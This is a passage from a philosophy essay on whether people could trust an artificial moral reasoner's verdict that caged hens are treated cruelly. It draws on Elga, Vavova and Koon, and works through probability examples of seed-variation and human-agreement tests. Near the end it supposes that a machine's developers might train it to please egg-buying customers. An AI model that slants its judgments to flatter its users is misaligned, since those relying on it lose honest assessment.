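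Moral disagreements are harder to treat this way. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who have opposite political views and disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these things, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion.

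This seems unfair to Beth, since Ann is using her own opinions as the standard. But Elga argues that if Ann sets aside her views on the whole cluster of issues, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but her opinion about whether those abilities make someone a good judge of ethics is connected to the views she has set aside.

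People could take a machine's verdict on cages seriously if it agreed with them about most other moral questions. If it also disagreed with them about prisoners, promises and dogs, they would have little basis for judging it. Vavova makes a similar point in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* about Clarisse, a psychopath who disagrees with you about every moral matter. Her opinion on abortion gives you less reason to doubt your own than the opinion of someone who otherwise shares your views. So if humans were wrong about nearly everything in ethics, a machine that discovered this would have great difficulty convincing them.

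### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova claims that nobody could find moral errors without assuming something about morality. This is one half of a dilemma she poses for evolutionary debunkers, who argue that our moral beliefs are probably wrong because evolution shaped them for survival rather than truth.

An influence that isn't directed at truth can still lead to true beliefs. Evolution also shaped our beliefs about cliffs and tigers, and these are mostly true because mistakes about them get people killed. The debunker therefore needs to add that in ethics, the beliefs that help us survive differ from the true ones. Vavova's dilemma is about whether we may rely on any moral beliefs to assess this claim.

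Suppose first that we may assume that pain is bad and survival is good. Evolution favoured creatures that avoid pain and stay alive, so it seems to have given us at least some true moral beliefs. We can use those to find and correct false ones. For instance, it may once have been adaptive to distrust people who looked different, but we can recognise racial discrimination as wrong.

The debunker will object that this reply assumes the beliefs in dispute. Vavova compares it to telling an optometrist who suspects you are colour-blind that a chair is blue and looks blue to you.

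If we may not rely on any moral beliefs, then for all we know morality might require us to throw ourselves off cliffs, or it might require exactly what evolution inclined us to do. We cannot say that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones, because we have no idea what the true ones are like. Vavova compares this to being asked how likely two sealed boxes are to contain the same sorts of things, without being told anything about what is in either. The debunker has not given us evidence of error, so we have no reason to abandon our beliefs.

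Vavova presumes that our moral beliefs are trustworthy unless the debunker produces evidence against them. She does not claim to have shown that they are right.

### The same dilemma for a machine

Vavova's argument is about the moral beliefs people already have, which they can keep until someone gives them a reason not to. It leads to a different conclusion for an artificial reasoner, because nobody has to believe its verdicts until there is some reason to think it reliable.

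If people are allowed to use their moral beliefs to assess the machine, they can check whether it judges it wrong to starve prisoners and whether its argument about hens starts from premises they accept. They may learn something from the machine, but their assessment will be only as reliable as those beliefs.

If people may not use any moral beliefs, they have no evidence about whether the machine is right about hens. Suppose they think it equally likely that the machine is right 90% of the time and that it is wrong 90% of the time. The probability of a "cruel" verdict is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, if the cages are cruel, and also 50% if they are not. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the verdict gives them no evidence about the cages, even if the machine is in fact right 90% of the time.

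### Beliefs chosen by roulette

In *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2024) rejects the rule behind the second half of Vavova's dilemma. The rule, which Koon calls Background, is that people cannot show that their beliefs about a subject are likely to be unreliable without knowing or assuming something about that subject.

Koon offers several counterexamples. In one, a child called Madeleine hears about "morphic resonance fields" on a television show and asks her father whether she would be a reliable judge of where they are. He says no, which gives her good reason to distrust any judgment she makes about them, although she has no idea what they are. In another, Marcus discovers that all his beliefs about these fields came from a microchip that swindlers put in his brain.

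Vavova could reply that Madeleine is relying on her father's knowledge of the subject. But another of Koon's examples requires no knowledge of the subject. In it, each pocket of a roulette wheel stands for a different set of beliefs, and the sets largely contradict one another. Most sets must then contain many false beliefs, so a set chosen by a spin is probably unreliable, whatever the beliefs are about.

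Koon argues that the evolution of morality was similar, because small changes in our ancestors' genes or surroundings could have given us very different moral instincts. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are much more violent. The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks this is because chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food, while bonobos, on the other side of the Congo River, did not.

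The roulette example seems to refute Background as a general rule, but it does not cast doubt on all our moral beliefs. It works only where the sets of beliefs contradict each other. If our ancestors had evolved differently and their descendants used "wrong" for a different concept, as in Eklund's Alternative, their beliefs and ours could all be true. The example also gives no reason to doubt a belief that appears in every pocket. Koon accepts that natural selection would have favoured seeing one's own pain as bad in almost any conditions our ancestors might have faced. That belief is close to the one Vavova starts from when correcting the others.

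Koon also argues that our moral instincts evolved to make us cooperate rather than to track moral truth, much as Marcus's microchip served the swindlers. This argument would cover beliefs about pain. Vavova would ask how we know that the useful beliefs differ from the true ones. Koon answers that people who suspend judgment don't have to assume this. They only have to avoid treating the possibility that the useful beliefs are the true ones as much more likely than any other. But it is not obvious that someone with no moral beliefs should spread their confidence so evenly.

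Koon's roulette example suggests a test for machines. Developers could train the same system ten times, changing only the random numbers it starts with. If five copies call the cages cruel and five say they are not, and all ten mean the same thing by "cruel", a copy picked at random has a 50% chance of being right, whichever answer is correct. Developers would learn, without making any moral assumptions, that the method is unreliable on this question. But if all ten copies agreed, the test would not show whether they were right.

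The test can therefore give people a reason to distrust a machine, but not enough reason to trust it. Koon's examples have the same limitation, since they all show that someone's judgment is unreliable. If Madeleine's father had said yes, she could have trusted her own judgment, but only because she trusted his. In ethics, people disagree about whose judgment could be trusted in that way.

### Twenty agreed cases

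Developers would probably test a moral reasoner against human judgments. Suppose they choose 20 cases on which nearly everyone agrees, and accept a reasoner only if it gives the human answer to all of them. Like the agreement scores that researchers give language models, this test favours copying human judgments. If humans are wrong about one of the 20 cases, a reasoner that is right about all of them will match only 19 human answers and be rejected.

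Suppose a test requires a reasoner to agree with humans on all 20 cases. If humans have a 95% chance of being right about each case, and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right about all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The test would then reject a perfect reasoner about 64% of the time. Even if humans were right about each case 99% of the time, it would reject a perfect reasoner about 18% of the time.

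The developers could allow two mismatches. If humans are right 95% of the time, a perfect reasoner would pass 92% of the time. But a reasoner that copies humans and randomly changes one answer in ten would pass 68% of the time, up from 12% with no mismatches allowed.

The developers might reply that they use the 20 cases only to find a trustworthy reasoner, which they can then ask about something else. An accepted reasoner's agreement on those cases adds no evidence, because a reasoner that disagreed would have been rejected. Its verdict on hens could still be independent, because the test did not include hens.

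Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 200 candidates. Half are copiers, which always match humans on the 20 cases and would call the cages cruel 95% of the time, whether or not they are. The other half judge for themselves. Each of these has a 95% chance of matching humans on any one of the 20 cases, and would call the cages cruel 80% of the time if that is true and 30% if it is false. All 100 copiers pass the strict test, but only about 36 of the independent judges do. The table shows how a verdict would change the confidence of an inquirer who starts out 70% sure that the cages are cruel and cannot tell the two kinds of reasoner apart.

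| | Any candidate | A candidate that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is a copier | 50% | 74% |
| Inquirer's confidence if it says "cruel" | 77% | 73% |
| Inquirer's confidence if it says "not cruel" | 44% | 49% |

The test reduces independence but doesn't eliminate it. The more informative verdict is "not cruel", because copiers rarely give it. A real test would also remove some candidates that judge badly, which could make the remaining verdicts more valuable overall. These numbers don't include that benefit.

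The loss could be much greater if humans make the same mistake about hens as about one of the 20 cases. Suppose one case is about a calf kept tied up indoors from birth, and nearly everyone mistakenly approves on the ground that it cannot miss what it has never known. The test would reject the reasoners that avoided this mistake and keep those that made it themselves or copied it from humans. The reasoners that passed would probably make the same mistake about hens that have never lived outside a cage, so their verdicts on hens might be almost worthless, even though none of the 20 cases was about hens.

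Developers could reduce this problem by reading the arguments of reasoners that fail. If one disagreed about the calf and gave a reason that people found convincing on reflection, the developers could correct the answer key. They would still be using human moral judgment, but to assess an argument rather than to require agreement.

### What non-moral tests can support

Another approach is to test only abilities that people can measure without making moral judgments. Singer listed five marks of a moral expert: sound logic, some understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, relevant factual information and time to think. An AI system might soon meet all five better than any human. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that meeting all five does not guarantee reliability, since philosophy professors who do so still disagree about ethics.

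Consistency is one of the easier things to test. A reasoner that calls the same cages both cruel and not cruel must be wrong at least once, but a reasoner can avoid contradictions and still get every verdict wrong. Sherman discusses David Killoren's argument that many defenders of slavery held logically consistent views, and agrees that most pro-slavery positions could probably be made consistent.

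Some inconsistencies are hard to see in a single answer. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* surveys experiments on whether people's moral judgments change with things that should not matter, such as the order of the dilemmas. It finds some, but not strong, evidence that they do. Researchers could easily run the same experiments on a machine. If its verdict on cages depended on whether it had just read about prisoners, people would have a reason to distrust it. If the verdict stayed the same, they would know only that the order of the questions was not causing a mistake.

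Factual accuracy can support a verdict more directly when the moral disagreement depends on facts. Sherman points out that misinformation about race helped support slavery in the American South. Similarly, if someone approves of cages only because they believe hens do not suffer in them, a reasoner that knows more about hens has an advantage. It has no such advantage over someone who accepts that the hens suffer but thinks cheap eggs justify the suffering.

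People can also look for bias. According to Sherman, McGrath came to accept that abolitionists had good reason to distrust their opponents' moral judgment, because so many people profited from the slave trade. Egg producers and shoppers have a financial interest in keeping hens in cages. A machine does not eat eggs, so it lacks the shoppers' interest. McGrath mentions Montaigne's advice that people in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger to judge it, and a machine could fill that role. But it might have other biases, for example if its developers had trained it to please customers, most of whom buy eggs.

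Mathematics is the most impressive test that AI systems have passed, and it gives some reason to trust them with moral arguments. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude did in the proof released in November 2026, is less likely than most people to lose track of a long argument about hens. But logic alone does not settle whether the premises are true or how much the hens' suffering matters. Whether mathematical ability also helps with these judgments depends partly on what good moral judgment requires. Someone who thinks it mostly means applying principles consistently will give the proof more weight than someone who thinks it requires sympathy for the hens.
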